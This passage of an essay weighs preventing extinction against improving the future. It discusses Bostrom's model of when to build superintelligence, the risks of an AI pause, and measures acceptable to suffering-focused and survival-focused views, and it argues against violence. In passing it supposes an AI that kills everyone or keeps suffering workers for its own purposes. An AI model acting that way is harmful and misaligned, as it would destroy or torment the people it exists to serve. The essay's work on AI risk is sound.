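- **Weight 10:** 0.0009 from the first project and 0.001 from the second.

The first project is about seven times as good as the second at a weight of 1, but the second is slightly better at a weight of 10. The comparison would also change if the second project cost a tenth as much. For someone choosing between them, knowing what each project would achieve is at least as important as knowing whether an average takeover is better or worse than nothing.

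### Is survival good on average?

Human control may also lead to terrible futures, so the value of preventing extinction is in dispute. The fullest case in favour is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They judge the future by asking what future people or machines are likely to want, rather than using the simplest method, which is to add up the welfare of all sentient beings on Earth today and assume that the future will be similar but larger. They also argue that whoever replaced us might do worse, and that humanity may one day find something beyond Earth that deserves its help. Finally, they argue that work to prevent extinction also helps prevent smaller disasters that could damage civilisation for a very long time.

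They don't rely on a popular argument about keeping options open. According to that argument, survivors can always choose extinction later if the future turns out badly, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Suppose that survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth +1 or one worth −1. If people always recognised the bad future in time and peacefully brought civilisation to an end, survival would be worth 0.5 on average. If they did so only one time in ten, it would be worth

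0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.05

The lower figure is more realistic, because in most of the worst futures, whoever is in charge doesn't want to end the suffering. A fanatic who believes in eternal punishment won't end it, and neither will an AI that needs the workers who are suffering. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy thesis, rejects the argument, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz do.

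The article has drawn several replies. A group on the EA Forum that looked for weaknesses in it described why preventing extinction could do more harm than good on average. DiGiovanni disputed both its moral premises and its predictions about future civilisations. He concluded that the value of preventing extinction isn't robustly positive, and that reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the course of the future is more promising. Jacy Reese Anthis argued in 2022 that people who work on the long-term future had assumed too readily that it would be good.

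These criticisms are weaker than the claim that extinction would be better. A value is not robustly positive if it is positive on some reasonable assumptions and negative on others. Someone unsure which assumptions are right has a reason to look for work that helps on both sets, but no good reason to want humanity to die out.

### Surviving or doing better

In 2025 the EA Forum held a week-long debate on whether it was better for the next person or donor to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. People voted on both sides in the *Discussion Thread*, and much of the disagreement was about what anyone can achieve. Several people who thought improving the future mattered more still voted for preventing extinction, because they saw no reliable way to make the future better. One was willing to treat a rise from 0 to 1 percent of the possible value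 as equal to a rise from 98 to 99 percent, and thought extinction was one of very few events whose effects would certainly last.

Others replied that many people already have reason to fear extinction, while few are planning for a world with superintelligent AI. MacAskill's comparison of surviving and flourishing also favours improving the future, though it measures only the scale of the two problems. Some thought the future would be bad on average, for instance if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. One participant had "genuinely no idea", and another thought that was the most honest answer.

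The debate's wording also caused problems. The organisers defined "our" as broadly as Bostrom defines humanity, so it would not count as extinction if an AI killed everyone and carried on. One voter ignored the definition because it was so far from the usual meaning. The organisers then considered counting such a takeover as survival if the AI's world contained valuable digital minds, and as extinction otherwise. An objector pointed out that people would have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what the question meant.

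For AI, the distinction between preventing extinction and improving the future may matter little in practice. One participant thought most of the existential risk from AI wouldn't lead to human extinction, and classed nearly all work on that risk as improving the future. Another participant could do the same work hoping to prevent extinction.

### How fast to build superintelligence

Delay is where the choice of perspective matters most. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. They can expect to live for another 40 years on average. If a successful superintelligence ended ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if

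(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

Waiting may be better than either option if safety research is lowering the risk. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

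where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years, until it is about 19 percent. Waiting longer would cost more years of life through ordinary deaths than it would save.

More elaborate versions allow for impatience, a better quality of life and safety tests. In these versions, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years after the system is built but before its full release, because that is when researchers can learn most about it. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

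In Bostrom's model, people either live as they do now, live long and well, or die. A critic objected that this leaves out states worse than death, which the critic thought could easily follow if powerful people aligned an AI with themselves and used it to keep everyone else in servitude. A defender replied that Bostrom had deliberately set aside exotic considerations, but granted that ordinary people can imagine and fear a permanent victory for their political enemies. The critic's argument is stronger, because slavery and tyranny are at least as familiar as the medical advances that Bostrom includes.

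We can add the missing outcome. Let f be the share of failures that leave everyone alive and miserable for 1,400 years, and let k be the suffering weight. Building the AI now raises expected welfare if

x < 0.97 / (1 + k × f)

If one failure in ten is of this kind, the limit falls from 97 to 88 percent at a weight of 1, and to 49 percent at a weight of 10. The length of the misery matters even more. If only one failure in a hundred led to misery, but it lasted for a million years, the limit at a weight of 1 would be 12 percent. It would rise to 99 percent if a successful AI could also give people a million good years. The original limit of 97 percent is therefore not a safe guide, and neither is a calculation that assumes without justification that suffering can last longer than happiness.

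The best waiting time changes less. If one failure in ten leads to 1,400 years of misery, and that misery has a weight of 10, a failure is on average twice as bad as death. The best wait in the earlier example then rises from 9.4 to 16 years.

Whether we count future generations affects the best time to wait much more than whether a takeover would be worthless or terrible. If the only loss from waiting were the tiny share of the universe that becomes unreachable each year, and the risk kept shrinking by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 184 years. Adding a 0.1 percent chance each year that some other disaster would end civilisation shortens it to about 38 years. In both cases, valuing a takeover at −1 (terrible) instead of 0 (worthless) adds less than seven years.

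All these figures assume that people can choose the date. But Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause could fail or backfire, two of which could make a lasting dystopia more likely. The surveillance and policing needed to enforce a global ban might push the world towards totalitarian rule. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects, where a coup would be easier. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding describes the usual motive for a pause as letting work on safety and governance catch up with AI's abilities. People can share that motive whether they mainly fear extinction or torment, but they should consider how a pause would be enforced and what it would exempt, as well as how long it would last.

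### Measures that opponents can share

Knutsson proposes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally be limited to measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

Taken strictly, the rule would forbid far too much. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and 0.1 percent of the futures in which humanity survives contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Deflecting the asteroid raises the chance of such suffering from 0.099 to 0.1 percent, because it makes humanity more likely to survive. The rule would therefore forbid deflecting it, but few people would let the asteroid hit for that reason.

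However, the increase is small enough to offset easily. If the same programme also made astronomical suffering 1 percent less likely in the futures where humanity survives, the overall chance would stay at 0.099 percent. People who want humanity to survive could satisfy the rule by paying for both parts. This would be a good deal for them if the second part was cheap, and people who give priority to preventing suffering would have no reason to object.

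Many measures don't need a deal. Knutsson's examples include preventing great wars, improving political institutions and building some kinds of safety mechanisms into AI. A war between great powers could end humanity's chance of a happy future in space, which is what a traditional utilitarian fears most. It could also bring cruel people to power and lead to threats of torture, which matter most to someone with a lexical view. And it would kill people who are alive today. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* similarly argues that even if creating happy people has no value, extinction would be a vast harm because it would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths, the world population when the paper appeared.

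Groups that work against each other can also waste their money. If one spends a million dollars on speeding up space settlement and another spends a million on slowing it down, their efforts may cancel out. Both would do better to put the two million into preventing wars, even if neither thinks this is the best use of its own share.

People with different views still disagree about some projects. A shelter that let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe might seem excellent to someone who wants humanity to recover, but worrying to someone who expects the survivors' descendants to spread suffering through space. Some alignment research makes success more likely but might also make near misses more likely. In these cases, the decision depends on how much weight people give to suffering and on the probabilities they guess. They may be able to do no better than choose the versions of a project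 that the others find least objectionable.

Giving priority to suffering doesn't require accepting violence. In the 2025 debate, one person asked why those who expect a bad future don't try to make extinction more likely. The reply was that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Someone else added that persuading people to stop working on a project you think is harmful breaks no such rule.

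Knutsson's position gives a firmer reason. He doubts that positive value exists and sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet. But he treats involuntary extinction through mass death like any other mass killing, and considers ten billion deaths worse than ten million.

Even someone who cared only about total suffering would have strong reasons to reject violence. An attack meant to kill everyone would be far more likely to kill some people and leave the rest frightened, angry and looking for revenge. Knutsson lists conflict and ideas that favour revenge among the risk factors for astronomical suffering. Such an attack would also destroy the trust that shared projects depend on. If it did succeed, animals would go on suffering on Earth, and another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place.
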